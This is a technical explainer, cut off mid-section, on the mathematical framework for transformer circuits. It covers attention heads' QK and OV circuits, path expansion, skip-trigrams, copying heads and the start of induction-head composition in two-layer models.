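# The mathematical framework for transformer circuits and the evidence on induction heads

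## Transformers, attention heads and in-context learning

The Transformer is the neural network architecture behind most current language models, including those in assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Training, rather than a programmer, sets its weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, so a working model comes with no explanation of how it works. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), from the AI company Anthropic, rewrites a simplified Transformer as a sum of terms that a person can study one at a time. In two-layer models, it identifies a pair of components that together continue repeated sequences, and it names the second one the induction head. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), by largely the same group, argues that such heads may account for most of what language models gain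 from the text in their prompts. Researchers have been testing that claim since, and following their work requires knowing what is inside a Transformer and what they measure as "in-context learning".

### From a token to a prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of, typically, some 50,000 entries. The models that matter here are decoder-only. At every position in a text they give each vocabulary entry a probability of coming next, and they use only that position and the ones before it. (The original Transformer had a second half, an encoder, to support translation. Many modern language models leave it out.)

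If each word in the prompt "The Colosseum is in" counts as one token, the last token is "in". A table called the embedding matrix, $W_E$, turns this token into a vector, which is a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that position, the running sum that every later layer reads from and adds to. A layer's contribution stays in the sum unless a later layer subtracts it.

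Each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions, and it is the only part of the model that does. At the outset the vector for "in" holds nothing about the Colosseum, so if the model is to answer "Rome", attention has to bring something over from the second token. The other block, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector $h$ by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$ to each resulting number, and multiplies again to get back to the original length:

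$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard Transformer's parameters. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* that MLPs often transform features and retrieve facts, while attention mostly routes and combines information. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96 layers, each with both attention and an MLP.

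After the last layer, the unembedding matrix, $W_U$, turns the final vector into logits, one unbounded score per vocabulary entry. The softmax function converts these into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total. If "Rome" is the true next token and the model gave it probability 0.5, the loss is $-\ln 0.5$, or about 0.69 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. The loss would be 0 nats if the model had given "Rome" probability 1, and about 10.8 if it had given 50,000 tokens equal probability. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss.

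Real models also rescale each vector before a block reads it (layer normalisation) and add constant terms (biases). Elhage and colleagues leave both out of their equations because one can mostly fold them into the neighbouring weights.

### Inside one attention head

An attention block consists of several heads that run in parallel. GPT-2 Small, a model that turns up constantly in this literature, has 12 layers of 12 heads each. From the residual vector $x_i$ at position $i$, a head computes three shorter vectors with three learned matrices:

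$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i$$

An attention head uses three matrices to compute a query, a key and a value at each position. The dot product of the query at one position and the key at another scores how well they match, and softmax turns the scores for each query into weights that add up to 1. The attention pattern is the full table of these weights, where $A_{ij}$ is how much position $i$ draws from position $j$. The head then averages the value vectors using those weights. A fourth matrix, $W_O$, maps the average back to the width of the residual stream, and the model adds the result to the stream.

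*Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the Transformer, writes the central step for all positions at once:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values, and $d_k$ is the number of dimensions in each key. Without dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, vectors with many dimensions tend to produce very large dot products. Softmax then puts nearly all the weight on one position, which makes the gradients very small and slows training. A decoder-only model also masks the scores for later positions.

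Suppose that, for the query at "in", the scaled scores are 2 for "Colosseum" and 0 for each of the other three tokens. Softmax gives "Colosseum" a weight of $e^2/(e^2+3)$, about 0.71, and the others about 0.10 each. The head's output at "in" is then mostly a transformed copy of the residual stream at "Colosseum".

The 2017 paper describes joining the outputs of a layer's heads end to end and multiplying the result by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is the same as multiplying each head's output by its own block of that matrix and adding the results. The heads within a layer are therefore independent, so it makes sense to study a single one.

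### From attention patterns to circuits

Attention patterns were an obvious place to start because the weight between two words seems easy to interpret. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) examined all 144 heads in the base version of BERT, a Google model trained to fill in hidden words, which can attend both forwards and backwards. On 1,000 stretches of Wikipedia, four heads put more than half of their attention on the previous token and five on the next one. Some heads tracked grammar. The paper treated the word a head attended to most as its prediction, and one head linked direct objects to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy, compared with 40.0% for always picking the word at a fixed distance. But the best head for noun modifiers of nouns scored 70.4%, against 70.2% for the fixed-distance method, and no head did well on syntax as a whole. *A Primer in BERTology*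 (2020), a review of the research on BERT, lists several competing schemes for sorting heads into types.

One result in the BERT study shows the limits of such a catalogue. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention went to the marker that separates two passages of text. Yet when Clark and colleagues measured how much a small change in each attention weight would change the model's loss, the effect for the separator was close to zero. They suspect that heads attend to the separator when their function does not apply to the text. An attention pattern shows which positions a head draws from, but not what information it takes from them or whether any later layer uses it.

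Research on vision models had meanwhile taken on the more ambitious goal of reverse-engineering a network, which means recovering the algorithm it runs from its weights, much as a programmer might work back from a compiled program to readable source code. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) launched a series of articles in the online journal *Distill* that set out to do this for InceptionV1, an image classifier. The researchers studied circuits. A circuit is a set of features inside the network, often single neurons, together with the weights that connect them. One of their examples involves neurons that respond to curves of a particular orientation. The weights from an earlier, cruder curve detector to a later one form a grid, and the positive weights in that grid lie along the shape of the curve. Detectors for the opposite orientation connect with negative weights. To check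 their understanding, the researchers set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, and the result behaved much like the original.

An account of a circuit can be proved wrong, because someone who understands the circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. Olah and colleagues acknowledged that their evidence that the same circuits recur across networks was anecdotal, and that many neurons respond to several unrelated things (one fires for cat faces and for the fronts of cars), which makes the weights between them hard to interpret.

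Elhage and colleagues sought "an end-to-end mechanistic account" of language models, from the weights through to the behaviour. They say this goal distinguishes their work from the earlier BERT papers, which described attention patterns empirically. The methods from vision did not carry over directly, because a given weight in an image network always connects the same relative positions, whereas an attention head draws from different positions with every new text. Heads also feed other heads. For example, the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever followed it, depends on a head in an earlier layer that attends to the previous token. Examining the two attention patterns separately would not reveal that dependence.

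The account is based on models with at most two layers and no MLPs. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" calls the omission of MLPs a major weakness, since the researchers had made little progress in understanding MLP neurons.

### Two measures of in-context learning

A language model learns in context when it uses material in its prompt to predict better, with no change to its weights. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, popularized the term "in-context learning". OpenAI tested the model with an instruction alone (zero-shot), with one worked example (one-shot), and with as many examples as would fit, typically 10 to 100 (few-shot). On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, GPT-3 scored 81.5 zero-shot, 84.0 one-shot and 85.0 few-shot. Larger models gained more from examples.

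The definition of in-context learning above applies whether the model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one from its training. The GPT-3 paper left open which of these happens. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, notes that practitioners often use the term for cases where the model appears to be learning something new.

Few-shot accuracy is the measure that follows most directly from the GPT-3 tests. A prompt might be "sea → mer, bread → pain, cheese →", and the model is correct if it continues with "fromage". If it gets 73 of 100 such prompts right, its few-shot accuracy on the task is 73%. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) uses ten example pairs and one query per prompt and averages accuracy over 19 tasks, so the result depends on the choice of tasks.

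Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning without using specific tasks. In ordinary text, later tokens are easier to predict than earlier ones because more context is available. They compared the loss at the 50th token with the loss at the 500th, averaged over many texts. If a model's average loss is 3.0 nats at token 50 and 2.6 at token 500, the difference is 0.4 nats, so the geometric mean probability of the correct token is about 1.5 times as high with the extra 450 tokens of context. Token 500 is close to the end of a 512-token context, and by token 50 the language and type of document are usually clear. They call the two positions somewhat arbitrary but report that other choices lead to the same conclusions.

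Yin and Steinhardt call this quantity the token-loss difference, a better name than the original "in-context learning score" because it doesn't imply that the number measures in-context learning. The 2022 paper formally defines it as loss at token 500 minus loss at token 50, so more in-context learning gives a more negative number, but the paper reverses the order when describing its first argument. From here on, the difference is loss at token 50 minus loss at token 500, so a higher number means more in-context learning.

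The token-loss difference reflects everything a model gets from context, from a repeated surname to the topic of an article, so it cannot isolate any one skill. It also goes up if a model gets worse at token 50 and stays the same at token 500. Olsson and colleagues expected it to correlate on average with performance on specific tasks, but Yin and Steinhardt found that the two measures can diverge.

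### Ablation, patching and causal evidence

Much of the later evidence comes from two experimental techniques. Ablation removes a component's output while the model runs, to measure the resulting loss in performance. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with its average over a dataset, so the later layers receive input closer to what they normally get.

Activation patching replaces an internal value with the one the model computed on a different input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of running a model on "The Louvre is in", saving its activations, and then copying one of them into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carries information about which landmark the sentence is about. (Some papers call the same operation an interchange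 intervention.)

Patching only detects components that respond to the difference between the two inputs, so its results depend heavily on the choice of prompts. Both of these sentences are in English and ask for a location, so patching will not detect a component that handles English or locations in general.

The direction of the copying also affects what the experiment tests. Copying a value from an intact prompt into a corrupted run tests whether the value is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying a corrupted value into an intact run tests whether the original was necessary. The results can differ, for example because some models have backup heads that take over when the main head fails, which makes the main head look less important than it is. In one case that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect.

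Both techniques give causal evidence because the researcher changes one thing and observes the result. Correlational evidence comes from observing that two things vary together. If induction heads appear during training just as the token-loss difference jumps, the heads may have caused the jump, or some third change may have caused both. Ablating the heads helps to decide between these explanations for the model being studied. It still does not fully explain the algorithm, and Barez and colleagues note that the circuits researchers find typically explain 60 to 80% of the variance in a behaviour.

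Olsson and colleagues rate their own evidence that induction heads account for the majority of in-context learning. They call it strong and causal for small attention-only models, medium and causal for small models with MLPs, and medium and correlational for large models.

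## Reading a one-layer attention model from its weights

Elhage and colleagues rewrote the Transformer's equations in a form that gives the same output but is easier to read. A running model keeps its matrices separate because multiplying them together produces far larger matrices that would be too slow to run. But the rows and columns of these larger matrices correspond to tokens, so a person can look up what each entry does. This works best for a model with one attention layer and no MLPs. The models in the 2021 paper typically have 12 heads of 64 dimensions each, a residual stream of 768 dimensions and a context of 2,048 tokens.

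### The residual stream as a sum

A block reads from the residual stream by multiplying it by a matrix, and writes to it by adding a vector. Let $t_i$ be the one-hot vector for the token at position $i$, with a 1 in that token's entry and 0 everywhere else. The stream at that position is then exactly

$$x_i = W_E t_i + \sum_c \Delta_c(i)$$

where $\Delta_c(i)$ is the vector that component $c$, such as a head, has added. (Some models also add a vector for the position.)

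Because everything here is linear, we can calculate the direct connection between any two layers from their weights. Suppose layer 1 computes $a$ and writes $W_O^1 a$ to the stream, and layer 5 reads the stream with the matrix $W_I^5$. Layer 5 then receives $W_I^5 W_O^1 a$ plus contributions from other components. Elhage and colleagues call the product $W_I^5 W_O^1$ the virtual weights between the two layers. If the product is zero, layer 1's output has no direct effect on layer 5.

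Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, turns this into a single score for every pair of components in seven models, neurons included. For a component that writes with matrix $W$ and a later one that reads with matrix $R$, the score is

$$C = \frac{\lVert RW\rVert_F}{\lVert R\rVert_F\,\lVert W\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. If the two components had random orientations, the expected value of $C^2$ would be 1 divided by the width of the stream, so 1/768 in GPT-2 Small. That model has about 630 million pairs to score. As Wang points out, the result is a chart of the connections that the weights permit, and it says nothing about how much the model uses them on actual text. Any analysis of weights alone has the same limit.

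The residual stream itself is hard to interpret. Rotating it, together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's predictions unchanged, so the 300th number in a residual vector has no meaning of its own. The stream also carries the output of far more neurons than it has dimensions. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, 100 times as many neurons have written to the stream as it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues therefore multiply together the matrices that write to the stream and those that read from it, until the result is expressed in terms that do have their own meaning. In a small model, these are the input and output tokens.

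### One head as two matrices

Joining a layer's heads end to end amounts to adding them up, as explained earlier. In symbols, with $r^h$ for the result of head $h$:

$$\begin{bmatrix} W_O^1 & W_O^2 & \cdots \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} r^1 \\ r^2 \\ \vdots \end{bmatrix} = \sum_h W_O^h r^h$$

For a single head, the result at position $i$ is the average of the value vectors, weighted by the attention pattern. Since $W_O$ is linear, it can move inside that average:

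$$h(x)_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij} W_V x_j = \sum_j A_{ij}\,(W_O W_V)\,x_j$$

The value vectors have now dropped out, and only the product $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$ remains. Elhage and colleagues write this as

$$h(x) = (A \otimes W_O W_V)\cdot x$$

In this notation, $x$ is a table with one residual vector for each position. The matrix to the left of $\otimes$ mixes positions, and the one to the right transforms each vector separately. Applying the two operations in either order gives the same result.

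The attention pattern simplifies in the same way. The score between positions $i$ and $j$ is

$$q_i^T k_j = (W_Q x_i)^T (W_K x_j) = x_i^T\,(W_Q^T W_K)\,x_j$$

so the pattern depends on the query and key matrices only through $W_{QK} = W_Q^T W_K$. (I.e. one could rotate every query and every key by the same angle and get identical attention. The factor $1/\sqrt{d_k}$ can go into $W_Q$.) A head thus has two working parts. The QK circuit decides where it attends, and the OV circuit decides what an attended token contributes.

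Both products are low-rank. In a model of this size, $W_{OV}$ is a 768 by 768 matrix with 589,824 entries, but its rank is at most 64 because everything passes through a 64-dimensional value vector. The head can read at most 64 of the 768 independent directions at the position it attends to, and write to at most 64. Heads could in principle avoid interference by using separate directions. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) compares heads in a language model and finds that they tend to read from distinct subspaces and write to slightly less distinct ones, but describes both effects as very weak.

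Splitting a head in two also suggests running the model twice on the same text, first to record every attention pattern and then with those patterns held fixed. In an attention-only model, the softmax in the attention pattern is the only nonlinear step before the logits, so fixing the patterns makes the logits a linear function of the tokens. One can then divide the logits exactly among the sources that contributed to them.

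Anthropic's researchers still froze attention patterns four years later, in the attribution graphs they used to trace how features inside Claude 3.5 Haiku influence one another. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) describe the problem with this in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. One of their prompts was a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with three options, of which B was 1945. The graph had an edge leading straight from the "B" in the list to the answer "B". This was correct but didn't explain why the heads attended to B rather than A or C, because freezing the pattern takes that as given. For many prompts, they say, the omission made the graphs useless. To fix this, they return to the formula for the attention score, write the residual vectors at both positions as sums of features, and multiply out, which shows how much each pair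 of features adds to the score. In this case the heads responded to features marking a correct answer.

### From no layers to one

Take away all the layers and the model only embeds a token and unembeds it:

$$T = W_U W_E$$

The product $W_U W_E$ is a table with a row and a column for every vocabulary entry. It doesn't depend on earlier tokens, so at best it can match bigram statistics, meaning how often each token follows each other token. If "Obama" came after "Barack" 90% of the time and "Hussein" 3% of the time, their ideal logits in the "Barack" column would differ by $\ln(0.90/0.03)$, or about 3.4. The fit can only be approximate, because with 50,000 tokens the table has 2.5 billion entries, but its rank cannot exceed the width of the residual stream. Although $W_U$ is called the unembedding, we shouldn't expect it to be the inverse of $W_E$, because the table would then predict that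 every token follows itself.

One attention layer adds a middle factor to the product. The tokens go through the embedding, then through the layer (which passes its input along unchanged and adds each head's output), and finally through the unembedding:

$$T = (\mathrm{Id}\otimes W_U)\cdot\Big(\mathrm{Id} + \sum_h A^h \otimes W_{OV}^h\Big)\cdot(\mathrm{Id}\otimes W_E)$$

Multiplying out the brackets is the step called path expansion. It turns a product with one factor per layer into a sum with one term per route from input to output:

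$$T = \mathrm{Id}\otimes W_U W_E \;+\; \sum_h A^h \otimes \big(W_U W_{OV}^h W_E\big)$$

or, for the logits at a single position $i$,

$$T_i = W_U W_E\,t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j\le i} A^h_{ij}\,\big(W_U W_{OV}^h W_E\big)\,t_j$$

The first term is the direct path, which has the same form as the zero-layer model. In the trained model, it represents whatever bigram statistics the heads do not. Each head adds one more term, so a model with 12 heads has 13 terms.

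The attention patterns in these terms come from the tokens too:

$$A^h = \mathrm{softmax}\big(t^T\,W_E^T W_{QK}^h W_E\,t\big)$$

with later positions masked. *Explaining the Transformer Circuits Framework by Example*, a walk-through of the algebra, notes that without the softmax and the input, two fixed matrices are left for each head, $W_E^T W_{QK}^h W_E$ and $W_U W_{OV}^h W_E$. Both map tokens to tokens. They are the head's QK and OV circuits carried all the way out to the vocabulary, and anyone with the weights can compute them without running the model on any text.

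Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that little of this mathematics was new in December 2021. They single out *Attention is not all you need* (Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, 2021), which had derived the same sum over paths that March. In each layer, a path either goes through one head or skips the layer, so a model with $L$ layers of $H$ heads has $(H+1)^L$ paths. The one-layer model has 13, and a model with the 12 layers of 12 heads in GPT-2 Small has about 23 trillion, even with the MLPs left out.

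Dong and colleagues proved that in a deep stack of attention layers with no MLPs and no residual stream, the vectors at all positions rapidly become identical. They used the decomposition to argue that the short paths created by the residual stream prevent this. Elhage and colleagues see their contribution as applying this kind of algebra to interpretability.

### Skip-trigrams

Each head term involves three tokens. In "keep ... in mind", the head attends from the current token, "in", to an earlier one, "keep", and changes the probability that "mind" comes next. A pattern of this form, "A ... B C", is called a skip-trigram. The QK circuit has an entry for each pair of A and B, which gives the attention score, and the OV circuit has one for each pair of A and C, which gives the change in C's logit per unit of attention. One can find skip-trigrams by picking a source token A and listing its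 largest entries in each circuit.

Doing this for real models reveals much specific knowledge. One head entry links "Israel" and a later "K" to "nes", as in Knesset, Israel's parliament. Other entries reflect the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. It often stores a name with the space in front of it, so " Ralph" is one token, while "Ralph" at the start of a paragraph becomes "R" and "alph". Some heads partly specialise in such names, attending from "R" back to " Ralph" and making "alph" more likely. Another entry links "lambda" and a later backslash in LaTeX, the typesetting language, to a repeat of "lambda".

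Large entries are easier to interpret than small ones. An entry near zero might mean the pattern is useless, or that another head already handles it. Attention scores are also hard to compare between different current tokens. Adding 5 to every score in one row of the QK circuit would not change the attention pattern, because softmax depends only on differences within the row. Elhage and colleagues found no clearly right way to normalise the rows.

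### Ten copying heads out of twelve

Copying is the most common behavior of these heads. A copying head's OV circuit raises the logit of whatever token the head attends to, and its QK circuit attends to tokens that could plausibly come next. Together they repeat an earlier token where the bigram statistics allow it. Elhage and colleagues call this a very primitive form of in-context learning. It is cruder than induction because attention in a one-layer model can't depend on which token came just before the earlier occurrence.

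"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" uses eigenvalues to count copying heads without reading billions of matrix entries. A vector $v$ is an eigenvector of a matrix $M$ if multiplying by $M$ only rescales it, so that $Mv = \lambda v$. The factor $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue. For an OV circuit, $v$ is a weighted combination of tokens, such as a single word with and without a capital letter, or all plural nouns. If $\lambda$ is positive, attending to this combination raises the logits of the same combination. If $\lambda$ is negative, attending to it lowers them. A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and many complex ones.

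The usual summary score is

$$\frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|}$$

which is 1 if all the eigenvalues are positive, $-1$ if they are all negative, and close to 0 for a random matrix. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) calls it the fraction of positive eigenvalues, which is a slightly odd name for a number that came out at $-0.65$ for one of the QK circuits in its two-head, one-layer model. The calculation is cheaper than it looks. The products $AB$ and $BA$ have the same nonzero eigenvalues, so one can reorder the factors of a 50,000 by 50,000 OV circuit and work with a 64 by 64 matrix.

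By this test, 10 of the 12 heads in the one-layer model copy to a significant degree. Elhage and colleagues got the same impression from reading the expanded weights.

Positive eigenvalues are strong evidence of copying, but they don't prove it. Take a vocabulary of two tokens, "cat" and "dog", and this OV circuit:

| Change in logit | Attending to "cat" | Attending to "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| "cat" | +5 | +1 |
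| "dog" | −8 | −1 |

The matrix's eigenvalues are 1 and 3, so it gets a perfect score of 1. Yet attending to "dog" makes "dog" less likely and "cat" more likely. This can happen because the eigenvectors are not at right angles to each other, so the effect on a single token can be very different from the effect on the eigenvectors. A perfect score does guarantee copying on average, because the sum of the eigenvalues equals the sum of the diagonal entries, here $5 - 1 = 4$, and each diagonal entry is a token's effect on itself.

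Two stricter tests are to examine the diagonal directly and to count how often a token raises its own logit more than any other. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) applies them to an induction head in a masked diffusion model, a kind of language model that fills in hidden tokens instead of writing from left to right. In a random sample of 26 tokens, attending to a token tended to raise that token's logit. Across the whole vocabulary, however, only about one in five tokens raised its own logit more than any other. I expect many heads that deserve the name "copying head" to show a similarly clear tendency with many exceptions.

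The word "copying" is a bit loose. In slightly larger models, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, rather than any individual token. This helps the model choose pronouns and conjugate verbs.

### Why "keep in mind" leads to "keep in bay"

A head has to store its skip-trigrams in two separate tables, and this produces a characteristic error. English has the phrases "keep in mind" and "keep at bay", often with other words after "keep". Suppose one head handles both. At "in" it puts a weight of 0.5 on the earlier "keep", and at "at" it puts 0.4 there. When it attends to "keep", its OV circuit adds 4 to the logit of "mind" and 3 to the logit of "bay", multiplied by the attention weight. The contributions are then:

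| Current token | Attention to "keep" | Added to "mind" | Added to "bay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "in" | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| "at" | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.2 |

The head correctly raises "in mind" and "at bay", but it also raises "in bay" and "at mind". A logit increase of 1.5 makes "bay" about 4.5 times as likely relative to any token whose logit the head doesn't change.

Different numbers would not eliminate the unwanted contributions. Each contribution is an attention weight, which depends on "keep" and the current token, times an OV entry, which depends on "keep" and the next token but not on whether the current token is "in" or "at". So the product of the two wanted contributions always equals the product of the two unwanted ones (here $2.0 \times 1.2 = 1.5 \times 1.6 = 2.4$), and if both wanted contributions are positive, neither unwanted one can be zero.

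The direct path can hide the problem by making "bay" very unlikely after "in". But it applies the same penalty to every text, so "in bay" is still more likely in a text where "keep" came earlier than in one where it didn't. Adding a second head solves the problem, because each head can then handle one phrase, but this stops working once more phrases start from the same word than there are heads. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* discusses this situation and describes a two-head model in which one head writes a prediction and the other writes its negative to cancel it when the source token is the wrong one.

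Elhage and colleagues found errors of this kind very common in the expanded weights, although they chose their published examples to be interesting. They did not measure how much the errors increase the loss, and they left open whether larger models make them. Even so, this is a nice result for interpretability, because the algebra makes it obvious why the model boosts "keep in bay", which would be hard to explain from its outputs alone.

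### Heads have a limited amount of attention

The paper describes one-layer models as an ensemble of a bigram model and several skip-trigram models, which is not quite right mathematically. The weights in each row of an attention pattern must add up to 1, so the effect of "keep" on "mind" depends on every other token in the text.

In the Colosseum example, "keep" has a score of 2 and three other tokens have scores of 0, so "keep" gets an attention weight of 0.71. With an OV entry of 4, it adds about 2.8 to the logit of "mind". If the text contains one more token, with a score of 4 and OV entries of zero, the weight on "keep" drops to 0.11 and its contribution falls below 0.5. The new token suppresses most of the skip-trigram's effect while adding nothing to any logit, and a list of separate skip-trigrams would not show this interaction.

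With two heads, a model can use this competition to do things that skip-trigrams cannot. Suppose every text is "red" or "blue", then "cat" or "dog", then a colon. The next token is "yes" after "red cat" and "blue dog", and "no" after "red dog" and "blue cat". Skip-trigrams add a fixed amount for the colour and a fixed amount for the animal to the score of each possible next token. For any next token, the scores after "red cat" and "blue dog" must therefore have the same sum as the scores after "red dog" and "blue cat", since both pairs contain the same four words. This means skip-trigrams can't favour "yes" after both texts in the first pair and "no" after both texts in the second.

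A one-layer model easily solves the task with two attention heads. At the colon, the first head gives "blue" a very high attention score and writes nothing when it attends there. If "blue" is absent, the head attends to the animal and writes "yes" for "cat" and "no" for "dog". The second head does the same with "red" in place of "blue", but writes "no" for "cat" and "yes" for "dog".

Elhage and colleagues note that the attention pattern depends on all the source tokens. The skip-trigram description may still be a decent approximation for most of what a trained model does, but one can't tell this from the weights alone, because it depends on which tokens tend to appear together. The same difficulty limits later work on attribution graphs. Kamath and colleagues can break down the attention score at any one position, but explaining the pattern may require knowing why the head did not attend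 elsewhere, and they have no automatic way to find the positions that matter.

### What the equations leave out

**Biases** matter least. In an attention-only model, the constants in the value and output steps pass through attention unchanged, because an average of identical vectors is that same vector. Dong and colleagues show that these constants add up to a single constant vector, however many layers and heads there are. Query biases can affect attention, since they give some tokens a higher score whatever the current token is. They can be absorbed into the weight matrices by adding a dimension to the residual stream that always equals 1.

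Layer normalisation is harder to handle. It subtracts the mean of a vector, divides by the standard deviation, multiplies by learned weights and adds a learned constant. Every step except the division is linear, so it can be folded into the neighbouring matrices. The division rescales all the paths through that point by the same factor, which changes from one token to the next. In a one-layer model, this is harmless at the input because one can normalise each embedding vector in advance. In deeper models, it makes paths through different layers hard to compare.

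Elhage and colleagues considered leaving out layer normalisation a superficial change. There is now decent evidence that models can do without it, but that analysts can't ignore it as safely as this view suggests. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) replaced the standard deviation with a constant in all four sizes of GPT-2, one normalisation step at a time, while continuing to train the model. On held-out web text, the final loss of GPT-2 Small was 0.07 nats higher than that of a copy that had the same extra training but kept its normalisation, and the gap for the largest version was 0.03 nats.

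They also tested direct logit attribution, which multiplies a head's output by $W_U$ to estimate its direct effect on the logits while treating the scale factor as fixed. This gives the head's term in the path expansion. In the original GPT-2 Small, the estimates for the correct token missed the true direct effect by 49% of its average size, because removing a head also changes the scale factor for everything else. The error was zero in the version without normalisation. The 49% error is a good reason to be cautious about small differences between heads.

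The shared factor can also disturb attention. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) found that, in models trained on addition, changing the lengths of vectors by up to roughly 10% made a head that had concentrated on one token switch to another in about 1% of cases.

**Position** is missing from the equations partly because there are several competing ways to encode it. The models in the 2021 paper add a position vector $p_i$ just before computing queries and keys, so the score becomes

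$$(x_i + p_i)^T\,W_{QK}\,(x_j + p_j)$$

Multiplying this out gives four terms, one of which involves only the two positions. The vectors $p_i$ consist of sine waves, so moving along by one position rotates them. $W_{QK}$ can therefore favour a fixed distance by including the right rotation. A few heads in the one-layer models mostly do this, and one of them attends to either the current token or the previous one. The OV circuit never receives the position vectors, so its table stays valid.

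Rotary position encoding, now very common, changes the algebra more. It rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position. Writing $R_m$ for the rotation at position $m$, the score is

$$(R_i W_Q x_i)^T (R_j W_K x_j) = x_i^T\,W_Q^T R_i^T R_j W_K\,x_j = x_i^T\,\big(W_Q^T R_{j-i} W_K\big)\,x_j$$

because undoing one rotation and applying another leaves only the difference. The fixed matrix $W_Q^T W_K$ has become $W_Q^T R_{j-i} W_K$, which is different for each distance between the two tokens.

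For example, suppose queries and keys are two-dimensional and rotate by 30 degrees per position. A query and key that are identical unit vectors before rotation score 1 at distance zero, 0.87 at distance one, 0 at distance three and $-1$ at distance six. If $W_K$ instead starts each key 30 degrees ahead, the score peaks at the previous token. Real models rotate many pairs of dimensions at different speeds. One can still read the QK circuit, but it now has a separate table for each distance, so a context of 2,048 tokens has up to 2,048 tables.

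**MLPs** are by far the biggest omission. With two thirds of a standard model's parameters in the MLPs, one might hope to understand the remaining third, but many heads read from MLPs or write to them, so Elhage and colleagues expected the true share to be smaller. The path expansion does get as far as the neurons. In a one-layer Transformer with an MLP after the attention block, and with $W_I$ as the MLP's input matrix, the inputs to the neurons are

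$$a_{\text{pre}} = W_I W_E + \sum_h A^h \otimes \big(W_I W_{OV}^h W_E\big)$$

which has the same form as before, with neurons in place of output tokens. It shows how much each token excites each neuron, either directly or through a given head. On the far side, each neuron in the last MLP has a simple linear effect on the logits. In between is the nonlinear function $\sigma$, and one can't multiply through that. The only way forward is to work out what the neurons represent, and in 2021 the researchers had managed this mainly for some neurons about 5% of the way through a model, which respond to groups of short phrases with similar meanings.

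Anthropic has since made progress by training replacements for the MLPs, called transcoders, whose units are easier to interpret than neurons. Researchers who use transcoders study a substitute for the model, so they lose some of the exactness that made the one-layer algebra attractive.

### How far this counts as understanding

Elhage and colleagues say that whether a one-layer attention-only model is now fully understood depends on what one means by that. They claim to understand it as one might understand a giant linear regression from its weights, or a large database that one knows how to query. They write that there is "no longer any algorithmic mystery", but the tables contain far too much for anyone to keep in mind. A model with 12 heads has one table for the direct path, 12 for the OV circuits and 12 for the QK circuits. At 2.5 billion entries per table, the total is more than 60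 billion.

I think the comparison with linear regression is fair only once the attention patterns are frozen. A weight in a linear regression has the same effect whatever the other inputs are, but the effect of an attention score depends on the other inputs, as the red and blue example shows. Knowing every entry in the QK circuit is therefore not enough to say what the head does on typical text.

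The expansion also assumes that a head is a sensible unit to study, and later evidence from a larger model makes this doubtful. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a substitute for an attention layer in an 18-layer model. The substitute had 100,000 features, each of which could draw on any mixture of the layer's heads. When they restricted every feature to a single head, the substitute usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and the features were harder to interpret. They also found signs that where information moves is linked to what information moves, which makes it less natural to study the QK and OV circuits separately. They present these results as preliminary and say the main remaining problem is to explain why models attend where they do.

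## How two attention heads combine into an induction head

In a model with two attention layers, heads in the second layer can use the output of heads in the first. Without this connection, the second layer would only add more skip-trigrams. Elhage and colleagues found that small two-layer models use the connection mainly to continue sequences that have already appeared in the text.

### Queries, keys and values

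By the time a second-layer head runs, the residual stream at position $i$ holds the token's embedding plus the output of every first-layer head. For a single first-layer head $h_1$, these two parts are

$$u_i = W_E t_i, \qquad p_i = \sum_m A^{h_1}_{im}\,W_{OV}^{h_1}\,u_m$$

The second-layer head $h_2$ multiplies the sum $u_i + p_i$ by its query, key and value matrices. In Q-composition, the earlier head's output $p$ affects the later head's queries. In K-composition it affects the keys, and in V-composition it affects the values.

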